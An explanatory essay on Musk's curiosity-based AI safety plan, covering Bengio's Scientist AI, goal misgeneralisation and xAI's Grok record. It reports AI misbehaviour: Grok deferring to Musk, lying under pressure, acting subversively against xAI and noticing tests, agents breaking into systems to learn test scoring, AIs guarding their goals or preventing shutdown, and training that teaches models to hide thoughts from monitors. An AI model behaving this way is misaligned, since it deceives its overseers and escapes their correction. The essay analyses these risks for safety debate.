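The cause of the misbehaviour is also in dispute. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that it differs fundamentally from a change of persona. The closer a question was to the training material in the original model's representations, the worse the trained model answered, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data.

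None of these experiments shows that truthful training makes an AI care about people. Models trained on correct answers behaved about as well as before. Wang and colleagues repaired a misaligned model with about 120 examples of secure code, but it had behaved well before they misaligned it, so the examples probably restored what it had already learned. To test Musk's hope, somebody would have to train a model to be accurate without giving it any moral lessons, from its makers or from human writing, and see whether it came to care about people.

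Yudkowsky and Soares would not expect an AI that seeks the truth to come to care about people. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* (*If Anyone Builds It*), they agree with Musk that companies train their chatbots to be evasive and that this may bias the answers. But they think that whether an AI is evasive early on has little bearing on what it will pursue as a superintelligence.

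### A scientist that wants nothing

If understanding the world doesn't give a machine goals, perhaps someone can build a machine that understands a great deal but has no goals. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, proposes such a machine, called a Scientist AI, with Cohen and other colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the means to act. Their design keeps the intelligence, removes the goals and limits the system's actions to answering questions.

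One part of the system proposes theories that might explain the data, and another uses them to calculate how likely an answer is:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | theory, question) × P(theory | data)

The Scientist AI gives more weight to theories that are short and fit the data. It also learns from text labelled as something somebody wrote. An ordinary language model trained often enough on "the Earth is flat" may start to repeat it, whereas the Scientist AI looks for the best explanation of why somebody wrote those words. The designers hope that explaining people instead of imitating them will keep it from picking up human drives such as self-preservation.

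The designers also don't want it to be curious. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write in *The Scientist AI* that if two theories fit the past equally well, the system "rests in that ambiguity" and averages their predictions. In the earlier dog-owner example, a curious AI would hand out dogs at random to learn whether 18 or 30 per cent of the new owners died. A Scientist AI that thought the two theories equally likely would answer 24 per cent without running the experiment.

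| Danger | An AI with a curiosity drive | The Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on people | Runs them when watching can't settle a question | Reports its uncertainty |
| Taking Earth's matter and sunlight | Could learn more with more computers and telescopes | Has no wish to learn more |
| Replacing people | Does so if something else would teach it more | Does not prefer one world to another |
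| Chasing noise | Does so if its reward is prediction error | Does not choose what it observes |

A system whose only goal is accuracy might still be dangerous, because it could make the world easier to predict. For instance, if enough people trusted its election forecasts, it could predict a win for either candidate and the forecast would come true. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore keep its training independent of the consequences of its answers. They ask the system how likely an event would be under each of several answers it might give, but they acknowledge that checking these estimates is an open problem.

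Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build the system. In July 2026 it published a mathematical argument that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. A lack of goals also does not rule out mind crime, since predicting a war might mean simulating people in enough detail for them to suffer.

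The Scientist AI would not care about people, but it would not try to rule them either, so humans could go on governing themselves, though perhaps not all of them would. Bengio told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he now thinks a small group using AI to set up a dictatorship is probably more likely than humans losing control of AI by accident. His project is also small. He said it had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, though he expected far more from governments. Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, reports that critics doubt the design would be as sound in practice as in theory and think it may arrive too late to matter.

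The predictor may not stay passive for long, because companies want AIs that act. A user could already turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what somebody with a certain goal would do next, and then doing it. Bengio plans to build agents on top of it. He described to 80,000 Hours how a curious agent could choose the experiments with the most information gain while a guardrail blocks any that are too likely to harm people. He calls the guardrail's risk threshold "a normative choice" for society to make, so somebody would still have to answer Musk's question about whose morality to use.

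## Can curiosity be made an AI's ruling goal?

Musk's argument assumes that developers can give an AI a curiosity drive that will still govern it once it is superintelligent. Training might instead produce an AI that acts curious but has a different goal, or one that is curious at first and changes later. xAI has been building Grok with a similar aim to Musk's since 2023, so there is also a record to examine.

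### What reward teaches

Around 2010, people who worried about AI debated which long-term goal to choose, as if a programmer could write it in a file for the machine to read, as Alexander recalls in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*. Today's systems have no such file. Developers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the system behaves as they want. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the adjustment after each action is

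change in weights = step size × reward × the direction that makes the action more likely

The formula includes the action and its reward but not the reason for the action, so two goals that lead to the same action receive the same reward.

Alexander's earlier example of an AI that is curious only about things that already exist shows how this could go wrong.

1. The trainers reward the AI whenever it explores something, such as a buried city or an icy moon.
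2. At least two goals would make it do this. One is to learn about everything, and the other is to learn about everything that exists now.
3. Everything the AI can explore during training already exists, so both goals earn the same rewards, and the AI may end up with either.
4. Later, the AI becomes powerful enough to influence what comes into existence. If it has the first goal, it looks forward to what unborn children will do. If it has the second, it might stop people from having any, to keep the world simple.

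The trainers could catch this mistake if they thought to include newborn animals and new inventions in the training. Other goals would differ in their effects only once the AI had power over the whole solar system, and nobody can test that safely.

The trainers could reward a formal measure such as information gain instead of whatever looks curious to them. That would remove their errors of judgement, but the AI could still learn a different goal from the one they rewarded. For example, the curious agents that learned to play Super Mario Bros. avoided dying because it sent them back to scenes they could predict, but an agent whose learned goal was simply to avoid the start of the game would have avoided dying too.

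On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human appetite. Our ancestors on the savannah may have seemed to care about healthy meals, but the same tastes that led them to eat well now lead people to eat Oreos.

Musk's answer is to look inside the AI. When Patel asked how xAI would stop a model from cheating, for example by deleting a test and reporting that it had passed, Musk said developers need "really good debuggers" that can trace an error to the stage of training that caused it, and to individual neurons if necessary. He praised Anthropic's work on this. A good enough debugger could distinguish two goals that produce the same behaviour, which reward cannot do. Mowshowitz suspects, however, that Musk wants to use "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training an AI against the tool that reads its thoughts. This could teach the AI to hide its thoughts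 from the tool.

### Curiosity as a calculation

Suppose the trainers succeed and the AI really is curious. In If Anyone Builds It's *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would not need the drive, because it could calculate which things are useful to know:

value of information = expected value of the best choice after finding out − expected value of the best choice now

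They give the example of an odd-looking patch of soil. A curious person may dig there for no particular reason and find treasure. A machine without curiosity could also find it, by learning from experience how often odd patches hide something. If one patch in 1,000 contains something worth 5,000 units, digging is worth 5 units on average. The machine should dig if the effort uses up 3 units and walk on if it uses up 6. It could make the same calculation about a strange squawk from the bathroom, and would probably investigate every time.

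Human curiosity includes enjoying discovery and approving of that enjoyment. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that relying on such feelings is the best way to find things out. People were long satisfied with the story that an angry Thor threw lightning bolts, and students now find the mathematics of lightning dull, although it is far more useful than the myth. A superintelligence could adjust what it investigates much faster than evolution adjusts human feelings.

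If they are right, a superintelligence could study people thoroughly without finding them interesting in Musk's sense. Information has value in this calculation only if it could change a decision. An AI that wanted to build telescopes would need to know whether people could stop it, but once it knew that they couldn't, it might have no reason to study their music. An AI with a curiosity drive would keep studying the music until it had nothing left to learn.

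Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about boredom. They imagine a superintelligence that has a billion galaxies to use and wants to eat as much tasty cheesecake as possible, but cannot work out the best recipe in advance. It might spend its first million years turning one galaxy into every plausible kind of cheesecake, never trying the same kind twice, until further improvements became tiny. Then it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best kind it had found and eat that for ever. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it wouldn't care.

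The search uses only a billionth of the AI's galaxies. If the search makes the remaining cheesecake even a millionth tastier, the AI gains about a thousand times what it gave up. An AI can therefore have excellent reasons to explore for a million years and no reason to continue after that. During the search, an observer could easily mistake it for the curious AI that Musk wants.

This argument is about what a superintelligence would come to want if nobody gave it a curiosity drive. Musk proposes to give it one, and the argument doesn't show that he couldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans came to value curiosity.

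### Would a curious AI protect its curiosity?

Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI that starts with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with the more efficient calculation. Elsewhere in If Anyone Builds It, they argue that an agent would refuse to replace its goals. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes, and somebody offers to make it want happiness instead. The AI correctly predicts that it would be happy afterwards and would never want to change back, but it declines because it also predicts that there would be fewer cubes.

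The two claims are consistent if "curiosity" means different things in them. If learning is the AI's final goal, the AI is in the same position as the cube-maker. It would judge any change to its goal by how much it would learn afterwards. It would learn less if it wanted cubes instead, so it would keep its goal. But if curiosity is only an impulse that helps the AI pursue other goals, the AI would have reason to remove the impulse whenever it became a distraction, just as many people would take a pill to end their craving for crisps.

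Even an AI whose final goal is learning might stop acting curious. It might learn most in the long run by spending its first century building power stations, which would teach it very little. Meanwhile, it could ignore fascinating things, including people, for decades. It might also wonder what it would be like to want something else, but it could find out by changing a copy instead of itself.

Musk needs the AI to protect its goal, because otherwise the goal might not last. But an AI would protect whatever goal it had actually learned. If it was curious only about things that already exist, it would resist attempts to widen its interests, since a version with wider interests would allow more complications. Getting the goal right the first time therefore matters more when a superintelligence holds its goal firmly.

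### What xAI tells Grok

xAI directs Grok partly through a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's message. A copy of the prompt from February 2026, published by elifuzz, says that being curious, truth-seeking and "loving humanity" all "naturally stem" from one imperative, "Understand the Universe". This is Musk's philosophical argument in a single line, and it appears in a rule about how to answer ethical questions.

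A prompt is a weak way to give a model a goal, because the model receives it as text and xAI can replace it the next day. The line also assumes what Musk needs to prove. Like his reminder to Grok about human consciousness, it adds care for people separately from curiosity. In the same prompt, xAI instructs Grok not to search for Musk's beliefs when a user asks for its personal opinion on a contentious political topic.

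xAI added that kind of rule after an embarrassing July in 2025. Grok had already caused trouble that year. In February, users found that somebody had manipulated it so that it would not name Musk as a spreader of misinformation, and in May it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted, according to PolitiFact. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and announced on 4 July that it was much improved. Over that weekend, xAI told it to assume that subjective views from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could support. Within days it was making antisemitic accusations and calling itself "MechaHitler".

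xAI blamed a change to code that ran before the language model. Its statement, which the Dutch page *Groks instructies* reproduces, says that for 16 hours old code made Grok susceptible to what users had posted on X, including extremist views. xAI said this was independent of the model itself. It also blamed an instruction telling Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison noticed that this sentence did not appear in any of the prompts xAI had published.

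Musk himself put more of the blame on the model. He said Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", and complained that he had tried changing the system prompt but the problems were in the foundation model. He proposed training new versions on data without the material he thought had contaminated Grok's thinking. Both accounts could be partly true, since the code could explain why Grok read extremist posts and its eagerness to please could explain why it joined in. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect better data to solve the problem, because they think training an AI for truth-seeking does not make it reliably care about truth.

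Grok 4, which xAI released that month, behaved unexpectedly in two more ways. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet, found the "MechaHitler" meme and repeated it. When they asked what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could agree with them, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025). The prompt had not told it to do this. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that Grok looked up Musk's views when asked about immigration but not when asked for the best type of mango. It had apparently picked up a habit of deferring to its owner, which gave a company trying to build a truth-seeker good reason to worry.

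The New York Times tested how changes to the prompt affected Grok's answers. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok further to the right on more than half of the questions, though it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. So xAI could change many of Grok's answers by editing a few sentences, but could not set each opinion individually.

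### Safety work at xAI

Musk's plan also depends on the people who carry it out. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, left xAI in February 2026. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reported that six of the 12 founders had gone by then. One former employee told The Verge, a technology news site, that "Safety is a dead org at xAI". Another said that the company had no safety at all and that Musk regarded safety as a kind of censorship.

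Musk replied that xAI has no separate safety department because "everyone's job is safety". He called such departments fake, powerless and meant to reassure outsiders, and said that Tesla and SpaceX make the safest car and rocket without one. Mowshowitz answered that both companies do have safety teams, and that specialists are still needed when something is everyone's responsibility. xAI states on its *Trust & Safety* page that it hires safety researchers.

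Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that New Mexico was suing Musk and his companies, alleging that Grok had generated sexual images of real children living there and that the companies had not acted on their employees' warnings. A company that ignored warnings about today's product might also ignore early signs that an AI had learned the wrong goal, though neither case is about superintelligence.

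xAI's safety documents have become fuller. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the report in which developers usually describe their safety tests, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. In the framework it published that August, xAI (2025) said it might use numerical limits to manage risk. To judge whether people might lose control of a model, it used a test called MASK, which records what a model says when it has an incentive to lie, then finds out in a separate setting what it believes, and compares the two. The limit was lying less than half the time.

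AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* called it crazy to treat that as an acceptable risk. A week later, xAI announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time, according to an addition to the same article. xAI argued that this was not a serious concern because the model was for writing code and few people would use it as a general assistant.

The xAI framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 describes the company's mission as understanding the universe through "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI", without mentioning curiosity. xAI (2026) calls loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", although Musk says humans will inevitably lose control. The company promises to release a model only if the risks are acceptable, which it describes as an overall judgement based on all the evidence. Future of Life Institute's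 *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five companies, including xAI, "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) compares that model with Grok 4. The last three rows come from an automated audit, in which another program invents situations that tempt the model to misbehave.

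| Behaviour | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 27% |
| Acts subversively against xAI | 12% | 4% |
| Supports a user's delusions | 4% | 2% |
| Helps with misuse when the system prompt encourages it | 16% | 32% |

Grok improved on the first three measures. xAI attributes the last result to Grok obeying system prompts better, including harmful ones. No test in the card measures whether Grok is curious.

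The auditors also asked Grok what it would do if it had no duties or constraints. It expressed desires to modify itself, increase its intelligence, spread, and explore the universe. These resemble what Musk thinks an AI would need to do to understand the universe, but the card mentions no desire to preserve humanity.

xAI has released several models since then. Its latest is Grok 4.7, which it says has set records for refusing malicious requests about biology and hacking, according to Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. Such refusals make Grok harder to misuse, but they reveal little about what a later system would want.

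### From a chatbot to a superintelligence

Grok's stated desires are weak evidence of its actual goals, because a language model can describe a curious AI without being one. Its training data includes a great deal of science fiction in which machines long to explore space. Similarly, the "MechaHitler" episode does not show that Grok secretly wanted fascism. Grok has agreed with extremists at some times and searched for its owner's opinions at others, so it seems to have no ruling goal.

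An AI's makers also learn less from its good behaviour than from its bad behaviour. Suppose they think it equally likely that an AI has learned the right goal or a slightly wrong one. An AI with the right goal passes their tests 95 per cent of the time, and one with the wrong goal passes 90 per cent, because the two goals rarely conflict in the tests. If the AI passes, the chance that it has the right goal rises only from 50 to 51 per cent. If it fails, the chance falls to 33 per cent. These figures are invented, but a pass will be weaker evidence than a failure whenever a wrong goal seldom affects how the AI behaves in the tests.

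Passing a test could be even less informative if the system can recognise that it is being tested. In xAI's audits, Grok 4.20 mentioned in 9 per cent of cases that it might be in a test, and the company acknowledges that the model could sometimes have recognised a test without mentioning it. A superintelligence could also do things that no chatbot can, such as preventing its makers from switching it off.

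Grok's record is better evidence about what developers can do now. xAI could not reliably get the behaviour it wanted, disagreed with its founder about the cause of a failure, and made Grok more willing to follow bad instructions while trying to make it follow instructions better. xAI also measurably improved Grok's honesty in less than a year. Developers may have better methods by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, but they may have only one chance to get its goal right.

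AI agents that act on their own are closer to the systems Musk has in mind. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test they were taking was scored. They broke in to get this knowledge, but probably sought it because it would help them score well.

### One value among several

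Musk could reply that he never meant curiosity to be the only ruling goal, since his later formula is truth, beauty and curiosity, and Grok's prompt adds love of humanity. Alexander sympathises with this version. He calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI and objects only to making it the whole safety plan.

xAI trains Grok to write code and answer questions as well as to seek the truth, so any AI descended from it will probably have many motives rather than curiosity alone. One of those motives might be the slight care for people that Christiano thinks could save humanity, especially while people still had something to teach the AI.

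But curiosity and care can also conflict. Suppose an AI scores each option like this:

score = a × what it learns + b × people's welfare

If an AI's goal adds curiosity, weighted by a, to concern for human welfare, weighted by b, it has two reasons to keep interesting people alive. If it could learn more by experimenting on them, the two terms conflict, and the AI goes ahead when a times the knowledge gained is greater than b times the harm. If its makers double the weight on curiosity, they have to double the weight on welfare too, or the AI will run experiments that it would previously have refused. A small weight on welfare might be enough to stop an AI from killing people for their atoms, but not to stop it from using them as experimental subjects.

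Adding truth and beauty as goals would not make the AI care about human welfare, because neither is about people. Its developers would still have to train it to care, and training can miss that target just as it can miss curiosity. For instance, the AI might learn to care about whether people look happy, which would have earned the same rewards. Developers who could make an AI care about human welfare would not need curiosity for safety, though they might want it for other reasons.

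### Trying, and being able to stop

When Patel pressed him on whether any of this would work, Musk said that "at least if you try, it's better than not trying". That is plausible if the alternative is to build the same AI without thinking about its goal, but developers could also try to give it a different goal.

Alexander thinks curiosity is a particularly risky goal to try to give an AI, because the goals closest to it are unusually bad. If developers aimed for benevolent curiosity and missed, the AI might want to vivisect people, whereas an AI that wanted something unrelated to people would have no special interest in doing so. Developers would also find it harder to get practice with curious AIs. Companies already use AIs that follow orders for office work, so they can find and fix problems before the systems become dangerous. It is less clear what work a maximally curious AI would do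 for them.

Some researchers hope to ask an AI slightly smarter than humans to work out how to make later ones safe. An AI that follows orders will at least attempt the problem, but Alexander points out that a maximally curious one may prefer to study insects, or find it just as interesting to work out how to make future AIs unsafe.

His main argument is still that Musk could tell an obedient AI to stop, whereas an AI with curiosity as its own goal would have reason to ignore him. An obedient AI therefore lets Musk try curiosity without committing to it, much as the landowner in the earlier example can still clear the forest later.

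The advantage lasts only as long as the AI actually follows orders. Alexander admits that researchers don't yet know how to reliably give an AI any goal, including obedience. An AI that had learned only to look obedient might ignore the one order that mattered. Obedience also makes an AI as dangerous as whoever gives the orders, and Grok 4.20's greater willingness to follow harmful instructions is a small example. Musk would add that nobody can command something vastly more intelligent than humanity. If so, an order to stop would work only on earlier systems, but developers have to learn from those systems.

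The other alternative is to not build a superintelligence. Musk said in 2023 that he would pause advanced AI development if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic. He now wants SpaceX to build the technology before others do. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI safety writer Rob Bensinger rejects the idea that humanity's only remaining chance is for an AI to find people worth keeping, and wants an international ban on developing superintelligence. He accepts that a ban won't happen by default, but says people can make it more likely by calling their elected representatives and writing for newspapers, and he sees no better option.
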